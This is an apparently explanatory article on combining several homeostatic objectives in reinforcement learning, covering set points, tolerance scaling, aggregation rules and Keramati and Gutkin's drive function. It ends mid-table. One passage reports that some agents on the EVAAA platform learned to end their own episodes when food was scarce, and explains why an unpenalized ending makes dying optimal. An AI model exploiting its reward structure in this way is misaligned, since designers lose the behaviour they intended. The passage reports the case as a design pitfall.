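# Aggregating multiple homeostatic objectives in multi-objective reinforcement learning

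## Set points, deviations and why a combining rule is needed

Homeostasis is the process by which living things hold internal conditions such as body temperature, blood sugar and water balance within a narrow range. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent earns reward for keeping several quantities near target values, not for maximizing any of them. Each quantity is a homeostatic variable, its target is its set point, and its distance from the set point is its deviation.

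Neuroscientists use this framework to explain how animals learn what to seek. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable (glucose level, temperature, the concentration of the blood plasma), and the set points mark the ideal position. Set points also arise outside biology. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir where people on the shores want the lake to stay within a certain range, while farmers downstream need the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it for irrigation.

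When an agent regulates a single variable, any move towards the set point is an improvement. With several variables, an action that brings one nearer its set point often takes another further away, so the agent needs an aggregation rule, a function or procedure that combines the deviations into one basis for choosing actions.

### An agent with three needs

For example, a simulated agent might live in a square enclosure ten steps on a side, with food in the north-west corner, water in the north-east corner and a heat lamp in the south-east corner. The agent has a food store and a water store, each with a set point of 60 units, and a body temperature with a set point of 37 °C. Every step uses one unit of food and one of water. Each step of eating adds five units to the food store, and each step of drinking adds five to the water store. The agent's body cools by 0.02 °C a step away from the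 lamp and warms by 0.1 °C a step under it, even past 37 °C.

This layout puts the needs in conflict. While the agent eats, its water store runs down and its body cools. The agent moves only north, south, east or west, so a round trip from food to water to lamp and back takes forty steps. Those steps alone use forty units from each store, two thirds of the set point. No behaviour can keep all three variables on target all the time.

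Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, built a similar world, a square with two resources in different places and a set point of 1 for one resource and 2 for the other. Their agent could walk, run, consume and rest, and it grew tired. Another similar world, Hungry-Thirsty, is one of the test problems in *LiveTune* (2023). It has food and water in randomly assigned corners of a grid, and the agent can eat only while it is not thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance on every step. The best course is to head for water when thirsty and for food otherwise. The environment fixes this order, whereas nothing outside the agent fixes the order in the enclosure with the lamp.

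### States, actions, policies and rewards

In the standard account, given in Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent chooses actions and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, a number that the agent seeks to maximize over time. The state is the information the agent uses to choose its actions. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) splits the state of a homeostatic agent into an internal part (the variables it must control) and an external part (its situation in the world). In the enclosure, the internal part is the two stores and the temperature, and the external part is the agent's position. The agent needs both to choose well. For example, halfway between food and water, it should go toward the water if its water store is empty and toward the food if its food store is empty.

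The actions are a step in one of four directions, eating, drinking and standing still. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning is the search for a good policy. What makes a policy good is its expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and matters a good deal when the resources are far apart. A drink ten steps away retains about 90% of its value if γ is 0.99 but only about 35% if γ is 0.9, so a low discount factor can keep a thirsty agent at the food under any aggregation rule.

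### Why raw amounts do not add up

The simplest reward would be a sum, with one point for every unit of food or water the agent takes in. Suppose the agent starts at the food with both stores at 60. Eating earns five points per step. The walk to the water takes ten steps and earns nothing, and drinking earns no more per step than eating. The best policy is therefore to stay at the food and keep eating, and after sixty steps the agent has 300 units of food and no water.

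Pihlakas (2025) argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that twice the normal amount of food does not make up for a lack of drink, nor does a lot of drink make up for missed meals. According to the paper, combining objectives with simple sums or linear weights often encourages an agent to push whichever objective is most convenient to an extreme.

Increasing a weight does not fix the sum. If a unit of water earned ten points and a unit of food one, the agent would stay at the water and starve. Because the quantities being added have no upper limit, enough food can outweigh an empty water store at any finite weight. Temperature adds another problem, since degrees and units of food have no common measure until the designer supplies one, such as the tolerance, which is how far a variable can move from its set point before the deviation matters.

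### What a set point adds to diminishing returns

Economists have a familiar remedy for this kind of one-sidedness, which is to let each further unit of a good count for less than the one before. Diminishing returns would indeed send the agent from a full food store to an empty water store. They would not make it stop drinking. The difference shows in what ten more units of water are worth to the agent, at different levels of the store, under three ways of valuing it:

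| Value of the water store | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60 | 60 to 70 | 70 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the level | +0.29 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Minus the distance from 60 | +10 | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Minus the squared distance from 60 | +500 | +300 | +100 | −100 | −300 |

With a logarithmic reward, each unit of water is worth less than the last but still adds reward, so an agent at the water with nothing better to do keeps drinking. If the reward instead penalizes the plain distance from the set point, every unit below the set point is worth the same and every unit above it is a loss. Penalizing the squared distance gives both diminishing returns below the set point and a loss above it. A designer can therefore have diminishing returns or a penalty on excess without the other, but only the penalty on excess makes a variable homeostatic.

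Pihlakas stresses that excess harms the objective the agent is pursuing, apart from any side effects on other objectives, and regards active avoidance of "too much" as a stricter principle than mild optimization. Yoshida and colleagues note that in homeostatic models, a portion of food that rewards a hungry organism gives a negative reward to one that is already at its set point or overfed. Keramati and Gutkin simulated thirsty agents that pressed a key for water. Some received all of it by mouth and others received half through a tube into the stomach, but both groups stopped after the same total, the amount that brought them to the set point.

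A set point thus removes the worst failure of the raw sum, in which surplus food makes up for missing water, because the best that food can contribute is a deviation of zero. But an agent that is short of both can still let its water fall to restore its food, and the set points do not determine how far it should do so.

### Several objectives at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses the same states, actions and policies as ordinary reinforcement learning but gives the agent a separate reward for each objective at each step. Hayes and colleagues define a multi-objective Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that outputs a vector of two or more numbers. The value of a policy is therefore also a vector, made up of the expected discounted total reward for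 each objective.

Work in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually assumes that a user's utility rises with every objective, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. This assumption suits the safety, time efficiency and energy efficiency objectives in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026). It does not suit the level of a food store with a set point of 60, because it would rank an agent with 300 units above one with 60. The objectives of a homeostatic agent must therefore be closeness to its set points, and the reward at each step is the vector of its three negated deviations. The deviations must be computed before any averaging over time, because a water store that swings between 0 and 120 can average exactly 60 and so appear to have no deviation.

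Vectors have no natural ranking. What can be said without further assumptions is that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Suppose, with invented figures, that four policies in the enclosure produce these average deviations, in tolerance units:

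| Policy | Food | Water | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stays at the food | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Long stays at the water | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Even rounds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Aimless wandering | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Each of the other three policies dominates wandering, but none of the three dominates another, because every gain in food comes with a loss in water. Pareto optimality therefore rules out wandering but does not choose among the rest. A rule that adds the deviations ranks either kind of long stay above the rounds (7 against 8), while a rule that uses only the worst deviation ranks the rounds above both (3 against 4). The agent's behaviour depends on which rule the designer picks, and the facts about the enclosure do not determine that choice.

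No weighted sum of the food and water deviations, with positive weights, makes the even rounds the best of the four policies, because one of the long stays always scores better. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 result that some linear weighting reaches any point on the Pareto front, but that result relies on random mixtures of policies. An agent that tossed a coin at the start of its life, and then kept to the food or to the water, would have an expected deviation of 2.5 in each, and on these averages it would dominate the rounds. In every actual life, though, one variable would be off by 4. Hayes and colleagues apply the utility function to the average outcome when the user cares about averages over many runs, and to the outcome of each run before averaging when each single run matters. For an animal, or any agent that has to stay in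 working order, each run matters.

Many multi-objective methods instead postpone the choice by learning a set of policies from which a person later selects one. Hayes and colleagues recommend this for the reservoir, which has many stakeholders. It can work for a homeostatic agent if someone is available to choose. An agent on its own, thirsty and cold between the water and the lamp, has to decide which to move towards, so it needs a rule in advance.

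### Three questions for any rule

A combining rule's most basic property is its rate of exchange between needs, such as how much extra deviation in water the agent accepts for one tolerance less deviation in food. If the rule adds plain deviations, the rate is always one. Other rules make the rate depend on the state, so that a given amount of water is worth more food to a parched agent than to one that is slightly dry. The rate in the rule also differs from the trade-off the agent achieves. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the weight on an objective need not double what the agent achieves on it, and in the enclosure the lamp's distance from the food affects the result as much as any weight.

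It also matters when the agent neglects a need, meaning that improving that need would not change its choice. Some neglect is useful because, as Pihlakas points out, an agent that kept its needs perfectly balanced at every moment would run between food and drink and collect too little of both. In the enclosure, an agent that ate for one step, crossed to the water, drank for one step and crossed back would gain five units of each in 22 steps but burn 22. Neglect is harmful when it lasts or when the neglected need is already far from its target.

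A combining rule also determines the depth of sacrifice, meaning how far one variable may fall while the others benefit, and whether enough small gains in food and warmth can outweigh an empty water store. Sacrifice differs from neglect, because an agent can ignore a slight thirst without any deep sacrifice, and a rule that counts thirst at every step can still let the water run out if the gains elsewhere are larger.

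### The main rules

Five rules, or families of rules, recur in the literature.

- Summed powered deviations: the agent raises each deviation to a power and adds the results to obtain its drive, a single number that is zero at the set points, as Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, does with the squares of three needs.
- The worst-variable rule, or maximin: the agent judges a state only by the variable that is furthest off target, much as the Tchebycheff function, one of the alternatives to linear weighting in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), scores a solution by its largest weighted shortfall.
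- Soft maximin: the agent adds up concave utilities, which give most weight to the worst variable and some weight to the others.
- Thresholded lexicographic ordering: the agent serves its objectives in a fixed order, each only up to its threshold, before the next one counts.
- Separate learners: each need has a learner of its own, and the learners compete over the next action, a design that Yoshida and colleagues credit to Dulberg and colleagues (2023).

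## Measuring different variables on one scale

A designer has to put deviations on a common scale before an aggregation rule can combine them. The choice of scale can affect which need the agent serves as much as the choice of rule does.

### From a reading to a deviation

The basic conversion is to subtract the set point from the reading and divide the distance by the tolerance:

deviation = |reading − set point| / tolerance

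Dividing each variable's distance from its target by its tolerance gives numbers with no unit, so a designer can compare them across variables.

Suppose a patient's body temperature is 39 °C, which is 2 °C above its set point, and blood sodium is 145 mmol/L, which is 5 mmol/L above its set point. The tolerances are 0.5 °C and 5 mmol/L. A rule that squares the raw deviations gets 4 for temperature and 25 for sodium, so it corrects sodium first. Dividing each deviation by its tolerance gives 4 and 1, which square to 16 and 1, so the rule corrects temperature first. This order makes medical sense because 39 °C is a clear fever, while 145 mmol/L is still at the edge of the normal range.

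The ranking of the unscaled deviations also depends on the unit. If temperature is measured in tenths of a degree, it is off by 20 and its squared deviation is 400, so the fever now outranks the sodium even though the patient hasn't changed. Scaling prevents this because the tolerance changes with the unit (0.5 °C becomes 5 tenths), so the scaled deviation stays at 4.

The theory of homeostatic agents does not specify how to scale the variables. Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula raises each variable's distance from its set point to a power, adds the results and takes a root. It has no tolerance or weight for any variable, so for real quantities the choice of units determines how much each variable counts relative to the others. Yoshida and colleagues require only that the drive be lowest at the set point and rise away from it, which holds with or without scaling. The survey *Emotion in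 Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) also notes that a designer may choose any distance measure.

Too much and too little of a variable are often not equally harmful, but a single tolerance treats them as if they were. In the enclosure with food, water and a lamp, an empty food store is a disaster, while a store of 120 mostly means the agent wasted time eating. The drive in Keramati and Gutkin's model is symmetric around the set point. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) uses a more general penalty, measured from a preferred range, partly because high and low values of a biological variable can mean different things. The simplest way to treat the two directions differently is to use one tolerance below the set point and another above it.

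A range also allows a penalty-free zone. The table shows the deviation of a food store with a set point of 60 under three treatments. The first uses a tolerance of 10 on both sides, the second uses a tolerance of 10 below and 30 above, and the third adds a penalty-free zone from 50 to 70 and measures deviation from that zone's nearer edge.

| Food store | 30 | 49 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
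| One tolerance | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate tolerances | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Separate tolerances and free zone | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The third row measures deviations from the edge of the zone, so they grow gradually from 0. If the designer instead ignored deviations inside the zone and counted them in full outside it, the deviation would jump from 0 to 1.1 as the store fell from 50 to 49, and one unit of food at that point would be worth more than ten units lower down. Candia-Rivera suggests soft boundaries with graded deviations, which avoid such jumps. Even with a free zone, an agent that plans ahead will fill its store well past the lower edge of 50 before a long walk to the water, because it would otherwise be penalized for the shortage on the way.

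A graded penalty is not enough for states from which an organism cannot recover, such as Keramati and Gutkin's example of a body temperature above 45 °C. Simulations usually mark such a limit by ending the episode, a single run of the simulated world. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the episode ends when the energy of either of two agents leaves the range from −1 to 1, with a set point of 0.

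Ending the episode is not a penalty in itself, though. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the drive, and an agent in a poor environment can do no better than a steady drive of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future rewards add up to −200, which it can avoid by crossing the limit at once. The designer must therefore penalize the crossing by more than 200, or the agent does best by dying. Something similar happened in *EVAAA*, a simulation platform whose agents must regulate satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage. Some agents learned to end their own episodes when they could not find food.

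### Tolerance and importance

Once each variable is measured in units of its own tolerance, an importance weight sets how much it counts relative to the others. Candia-Rivera's total cost, for example, multiplies each variable's penalty by its importance weight and adds the products.

Yoshida and Man's experiments include an unusual case in which a weight expresses only importance. In the simplest experiment, one agent has access to food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Both have the same kind of energy level, so the weight doesn't need to convert between units. The first agent's total drive is its own drive plus 0.5 times the partner's. With this weight, the agent learned to pass food and both stayed alive for long periods. Without it, the agent rarely passed food, even in a version where it could observe the partner's energy level.

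With squared deviations, a designer could drop the weights and set each variable's importance through its tolerance, because halving the tolerance has the same effect as multiplying the squared deviation by 4. This no longer holds if the designer changes the exponent. Halving the tolerance doubles the scaled deviation, which at the fourth power multiplies the penalty by 16, so a variable meant to count four times as much counts sixteen times as much. Separate weights keep importance fixed while the designer experiments with the shape of the penalty. Weights and tolerances also act differently when there is a free zone, because the zone's edges determine where the penalty begins and changing a weight doesn't move them.

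Neither the tolerance nor the weight should be adjusted to account for unreliable readings. Noise inflates squared deviations, so if a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of one tolerance, they add 1 to the squared deviation on average, even when the temperature is exactly on target. Lowering the weight on temperature would reduce this error, but it would reduce the response to a real fever by the same proportion. It is better to improve the estimate, for example by averaging several readings, or to subtract the expected contribution of the noise.

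Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, tested reliability and weight separately. Their simulated agent forages on a small grid and dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen crosses a lethal boundary. Drinking uses up oxygen because the water submerges the agent. One version of the agent moved a fixed budget of sensory accuracy to whichever need it believed was most pressing. Another left its sensory accuracy unchanged and increased its preference for food or water as the shortage grew. On eleven layouts, an agent with neither adjustment survived for 56% of the episode on average. Adjusting accuracy alone raised this to 83%, adjusting preferences alone to 67%, and adjusting both to 94%. The gain from preferences alone was uncertain, but in a further test on 72 layouts both adjustments helped on average, and each helped more when the other was present.

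The experiment shows that the two adjustments have different effects. On the original layouts, adjusting the preferences kept the most endangered need further from its lethal boundary, while accurate information had no clear effect on that distance and mainly reduced the agent's uncertainty about its own body. This is not a clean comparison of weights and sensors, because the preference adjustment could not target oxygen directly. Oxygen recovers on land, without any resource for the agent to seek.

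### Where the tolerance comes from

The designer of a simulation can scale each variable by its survivable limits, which the program already contains. To measure how well an agent is doing, Grimbly and colleagues divide each need's distance from its lethal boundary by the need's full range and record the smallest result.

Using limits as the scale has two weaknesses. First, harm usually begins long before death, and how long before differs between variables. If the tolerance for body temperature were the 8 °C between 37 °C and the point of no return at 45 °C, a fever of 39 °C would have a scaled deviation of only 0.25. Second, the scale leaves out how fast each variable changes. Under water, the agent of Grimbly and colleagues loses two levels of oxygen per step but only one level of hunger. If each need had a range of twelve levels, an agent halfway down both would have six steps left before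 it starved but only three before it suffocated. Where speeds differ this much, the time left before reaching the limit may be a better measure of urgency than the distance to it.

Expert ranges come closer to the idea of tolerance. Clinical laboratories commonly treat a sodium level between 135 and 145 mmol/L as normal, and half the width of that range gives the tolerance of 5 in the example above. One version of the reward in *EVAAA* uses the same scaling, dividing each variable's distance from its set point by an allowed deviation. However, expert ranges are often based on which values are common among healthy people, and a rare value is not necessarily harmful.

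A further approach derives the whole drive from a probability distribution. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive equals the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given internal state. Evolution has confined each species to a limited set of such states, so the improbable ones are those the organism has reason to avoid. For one variable with a normal distribution around its set point and a standard deviation σ, the probability density is proportional to

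exp(−(reading − set point)² / 2σ²)

and its negative logarithm, apart from a constant, is

(reading − set point)² / 2σ²

When variables are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add. The drive is half the sum of the squared distances, each divided by its variable's variance, so the standard deviation replaces the tolerance. If healthy body temperature had a standard deviation of 0.25 °C and sodium one of 2.5 mmol/L, the patient's drives would be 32 and 2. Their ratio is 16 to 1, the same as with the tolerances, because each standard deviation is half the corresponding tolerance.

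The logarithm also works for variables that have no measurable distance from a setpoint. In the food-sharing experiment, each agent's energy is either high or low, and Yoshida and Man assign these states desired probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The negative logarithms are about 0.05 and 3.0, so falling from high to low increases the drive by about 2.9. These probabilities express what the agent should prefer, not how often it has been in each state. Yoshida and colleagues mention another interpretation, from Hulme and colleagues, in which the drive function's properties match curves of survival probability. Survival probability fits the purpose of a tolerance more closely than frequency does, because it connects the scale to harm instead of rarity. However, it requires survival data, which a designer is less likely to have.

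### Variables that move together

Adding up the logarithms assumes that the variables are independent, but many bodily variables are not. Heart rate and body temperature, for instance, tend to rise together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the correlations between variables as well as their variances. For two variables with deviations a and b, in standard deviations and with their signs, and a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

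(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ is zero, this is the ordinary sum of squares. With a correlation of 0.8, the squared distance is 1.1 if both variables are one standard deviation high, and 10 if one is high and the other low by that amount. The sum of squares is 2 in both cases. Ageing researchers apply the Mahalanobis distance to sets of blood measurements as an index of physiological dysregulation, where it makes sense to treat a combination that is rare in healthy people as a warning sign.

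Using the Mahalanobis distance as a drive can mislead an agent. Its food and water stores both run down whenever it walks, so they may well be positively correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the water store is one standard deviation low and the food store is at its set point. The squared distance is 2.8. If the food store also falls by one standard deviation, the squared distance drops to 1.1, so an agent that minimizes the distance has a reason to let its food run down when it is short of water. With water at this level, the distance is smallest when food is 0.8 standard deviations below its set point. The correlation reflects how the agent lives, not what its body needs. A designer who wants each variable at its set point should therefore sum the separate squared deviations, unless the harm of one deviation really does depend on the other.

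### Scaling by the agent's own data

Reinforcement learning programs often divide each quantity by the standard deviation of its recent values. This is convenient because no one has to specify tolerances, but it can reverse a homeostatic agent's priorities.

Suppose an agent eats regularly but seldom drinks. Its food store stays close to 60, with a standard deviation of 2, while its water store swings widely, with a standard deviation of 20. If each deviation is divided by the variable's standard deviation, a food shortage of 4 units has a scaled deviation of 2, but the water store must be 40 units short to reach the same value. Neglecting water therefore makes thirst count for less, and further neglect widens the swings and reduces its weight again. If the program measures the spread around the set point, the average squared scaled deviation of every variable is exactly 1 however well the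 agent regulates it, so the average can't distinguish a healthy agent from a failing one.

Many programs also subtract the running average. This in effect moves the set point to wherever the agent has let the variable settle, so a water store that stays near 10 has a deviation of about zero. Keeping the true set point but dividing by the standard deviation around the average exaggerates the deviation instead. With a standard deviation of 2, the same store would be 25 standard deviations from its set point, and its weight would fall sharply as soon as the agent began to drink and the level began to vary more.

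Standardized readings don't cause this problem when used as inputs to the agent's neural network, where they only help it learn. Dividing the finished reward by a single running number is also fairly safe, since it scales every need equally and leaves the trade-offs between them unchanged. The drive, however, needs tolerances that the designer fixes beforehand, or at least estimates from a reference group that regulates itself well.

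### Set points in the wrong place

If a variable's set point is wrong, its deviation will be wrong however well it is scaled, and the agent may neglect other variables as a result. Suppose water and food should both be at 60, with a tolerance of 10 each, but the designer enters 80 for water. An agent with 60 units of water and 45 of food has enough water and too little food. With squared deviations, however, the next unit of water reduces its drive by 0.39 and the next unit of food by only 0.29, so it drinks. If no behaviour can reach the wrong set point, the effect lasts longer because the false shortage never goes away.

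An agent can also act as if its set point were wrong when the number entered is correct. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, on top of the reduction in drive. For a squared drive, they show that an agent with this bonus behaves exactly like one whose set point is higher by T/2K, where K is the amount of food in a portion. In the enclosure, where a step of eating adds five units, a bonus of 100 on the raw squared scale would move the effective set point from 60 to 70. The same bonus shifts it less when portions are larger. An agent with the correct set point that underestimates its food store by ten units would behave the same way. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's eating alone whether it overeats because of its set point, its sensor or an extra reward.

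If a designer is sure only that the right water level lies between 50 and 70, a free zone covering that range avoids penalizing an agent at the true optimum, but it also leaves the agent indifferent to small shortages.

Letting the set point adapt is a more ambitious remedy, but it can go wrong. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that shifts with experience could explain drug tolerance, and with it addiction and obesity. A set point that follows the agent's own history has the same defect as the running average, because after enough thirst the agent will treat thirst as normal. Some useful departures from the target also don't require a new set point. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which raises body temperature above normal but helps clear an infection. An agent that counts future deviations can accept the fever with its set point still at 37 °C, because the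 temporary error in temperature is smaller than the error it prevents.

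## Adding up powered deviations

Once all deviations are in tolerance units, a designer can add them up. The main decision is whether a large deviation counts in proportion to its size or more heavily. Two exponents in Keramati and Gutkin's drive function control this and related choices, and several common ways of adding deviations are special cases of that function.

### The drive function

The function dates from 2011, when Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, defined the drive of an animal with N homeostatic variables. With n as the power and m as the root, the formula is:

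drive = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + … + x_Nⁿ)^(1/m)

Here x₁ is the deviation of the first variable, x₂ is the deviation of the second, and so on. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an agent gains reward by approaching its set points and loses reward by moving away. If the agent discounts future rewards, maximizing this reward also minimizes the drive over time.

Small whole-number exponents give three familiar measures. The last column gives the drive of an agent whose food is off by 3 and water by 4.

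| n | m | Drive | Value for deviations of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sum of absolute deviations | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | Sum of squares | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | Euclidean distance | 5 |

In their 2014 article, Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly write that the drive reduces to the Euclidean distance when m = n = 1. In the example, exponents of 1 give 7, but the Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance to the set point, is 5. The 2011 paper and the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues give the correct values, m = n = 2.

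*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) defines the drive as a p-norm (the p-th root of the summed p-th powers) raised to a power q. This is the same family, with n = p and m = p/q.

### Exchange rates between needs

The power n determines how much of one need the agent will give up for another. Suppose food is off by x_f and water by x_w. A small improvement in food lowers the sum inside the root by n·x_fⁿ⁻¹ for each unit, and a small loss of water raises it by n·x_wⁿ⁻¹ for each unit. The drive stays the same if the two effects cancel, so for each unit of food restored the agent accepts an extra water deviation of

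rate = (x_f / x_w)ⁿ⁻¹

| Food deviation relative to water deviation | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as large | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Four times as large | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

With an exponent of n = 1, an agent that is starving and slightly thirsty values a unit of food and a unit of water equally, and will take whichever is closer. With n = 2, the value of food relative to water is proportional to the ratio of the food deviation to the water deviation. Higher powers make this relative value rise more steeply with the ratio, so the agent concentrates increasingly on its worst need.

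Powers above one also make the agent tolerant of small deviations from the set point. A deviation of 0.1 has a square of 0.01, so an agent with its water almost on target can let the level drift slightly with almost no penalty. With n = 1, the first tenth of a unit of deviation adds as much penalty as any other tenth.

Importance weights have less effect as n rises. If each powered deviation has a weight and water's weight is four times food's, equal small reductions in the two deviations are worth the same when food's deviation is 4^(1/(n−1)) times water's. That ratio is 4 when n = 2 but only about 1.6 when n = 4. Raising n to protect the worst need therefore also brings the agent closer to treating all needs as equally important.

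The rate does not depend on the exponent m. Taking a root of the sum changes the size of the drive but not the order of two states, because a larger sum always has a larger root. An agent whose drive is a sum of squares and one whose drive is a Euclidean distance therefore make the same choice between two certain outcomes when nothing else affects the choice.

### What the root does to the reward

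The root matters once the size of a reward counts, for example when the agent has to weigh a drink against the effort of walking to it or against a gamble. If T is the sum of the powered deviations, the reward for a small improvement in water is, per unit,

(n/m) · x_wⁿ⁻¹ · T^(1/m − 1)

Hunger affects this reward only through T. If m is 1, the last factor is always 1, so hunger doesn't change the reward for water. If m were less than 1, hunger would make water more rewarding. If m is greater than 1, the exponent on T is negative and hunger lowers the reward for water. This is cross-inhibition, which Keramati and Gutkin call the inhibitory effect of irrelevant drives. They compare it to complementary goods in economics, such as cake and coffee, each of which is worth more when the other is available.

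Thirst itself has two opposing effects when m is greater than 1. A larger water deviation raises the middle factor but also raises T, which lowers the last one. The reward per unit grows with thirst if

n − 1 > n · (1 − 1/m) · s

where s is water's share of T. The condition is hardest to meet when water is the only variable off target, because then s is 1 and the condition becomes n > m. The drive in that case is simply x_w to the power n/m, a curve that gets steeper with distance only if n is greater than m.

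The same steepening makes the agent averse to risk. Suppose water is 3 units below its setpoint, every other variable is at its setpoint, and the agent can either have one unit of water for certain or toss a coin for two units or nothing. With a sum of squares, the certain unit lowers the drive from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. The coin toss gives an average reward of 4, because winning lowers the drive to 1 and losing leaves it at 9. With the Euclidean distance, both options are worth exactly 1. An agent whose rewards grow with deprivation in this way must also be risk-averse, since both properties follow from the shape of the same curve.

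Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 article requires n > m > 1, but the 2011 paper prints m > n > 2 for the same formula. The derivation shows that only the 2014 order works. Under the 2011 order, with n = 3 and m = 4, an agent short of food alone would receive a reward of 0.55 for moving from 4 units off target to 3, but 1 for moving from 1 unit off to none, so food would be most rewarding to an agent that was nearly full. Yoshida and colleagues print m > n > 1, which agrees with the 2014 condition because they use m for the power.

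### Four findings about animals

Keramati and Gutkin chose the condition n > m > 1 because it reproduces four findings about behaviour, though the evidence is stronger for some of these findings than for others.

Larger portions are more rewarding, up to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin cite progressive ratio experiments, in which an animal must press a lever more and more times for each further reward. Rats had higher breakpoints, meaning they gave up later, when the rewards were bigger. Any positive exponents give this result, so it does not help to choose between them. For a sum-of-squares agent 3 units short of water, the reward rises to 9 for a drink of 3 units, falls back to zero for 6 units and is negative beyond that. Older models that multiply portion size by the degree of deprivation predict instead that reward keeps rising in proportion to portion size, and Keramati and Gutkin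 propose this difference as a test.

Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Breakpoints in rats rose with food deprivation, which supports n > m, at least for rats whose other needs were met. This result fits poorly with a plain sum of deviations, in which a pellet is worth the same to a starving rat as to a slightly hungry one.

The third finding is cross-inhibition. Strong thirst impairs rats' responses for food, and hunger suppresses their responses for water, according to the review of experiments that Keramati and Gutkin rely on. They add that a need for calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

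Newer studies support this. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, mice turned from social contact to feeding as their need for calories rose. According to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, mildly starved flies eat less sugar if they are also short of water. *Thirst interneurons that promote water seeking and limit feeding behavior in Drosophila* describes neurons in the fly brain that sense dehydration and regulate drinking and eating in opposite directions.

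Much of this evidence is also compatible with m = 1. A mouse may leave its companion for food because food has become more rewarding, even if company is as rewarding as before. To show cross-inhibition, an experiment has to measure how hard an animal will work for one reward while its need for another varies.

The sugar result has a different problem, because eating sugar makes a fly thirstier. Suppose a portion of sugar restores one unit of food and uses up a quarter of a unit of water, and the fly is 2 units short of food. With a plain sum of squares, eating the portion lowers the sum by 2.9 if the fly has enough water, but by only 0.9 if it is 4 units short of water. Thirst therefore suppresses eating even without a root in the formula.

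The effect of hunger on drinking is more informative, since drinking uses hardly any food. The theory does not cover the sexual behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin say that the theory applies only to rewards with an underlying regulatory system, and a reviewer, in a report published with their article, understood them to exclude sexual rewards.

Some researchers argue that habits show the opposite effect, in which a shift from being full to being hungry energizes every well-practised response, including water-seeking. Keramati and Gutkin explain this as a shortcut. A habit system that no longer stores which outcome each action leads to can only multiply all its stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. The rescaled values are accurate only if all deviations have grown by the same factor.

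For the fourth finding, risk aversion, Keramati and Gutkin appeal to economic theory and a simulation, not to a particular animal experiment. Their simulated agent moved between two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, and it learned to prefer the more predictable one. But the agent started at its set point, where a gamble can only move it above or below target. Even a plain sum of absolute deviations makes a guaranteed outcome better than a gamble there, so the result does not show that n must be greater than m.

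Yoshida and colleagues add that the agent is loss-averse. With a sum of squares and water 3 units below its setpoint, losing a unit gives a reward of −7 and gaining one gives a reward of 5. They relate this to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. The match is partial, because in prospect theory people often gamble to avoid a loss, whereas an agent with this drive prefers a certain small loss to a risky one with the same average. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 article lists this asymmetry among the patterns their model does not yet explain.

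### What the two commonest choices miss

The next table compares the reward for restoring one unit of water under four drives. The drive in the last column is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations (n = 4, m = 2).

| Situation | Sum of absolute deviations | Sum of squares | Euclidean distance | Root of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water from 1 to 0, food on target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
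| Water from 3 to 2, food on target | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Water from 3 to 2, food off by 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.53 | 1.87 |

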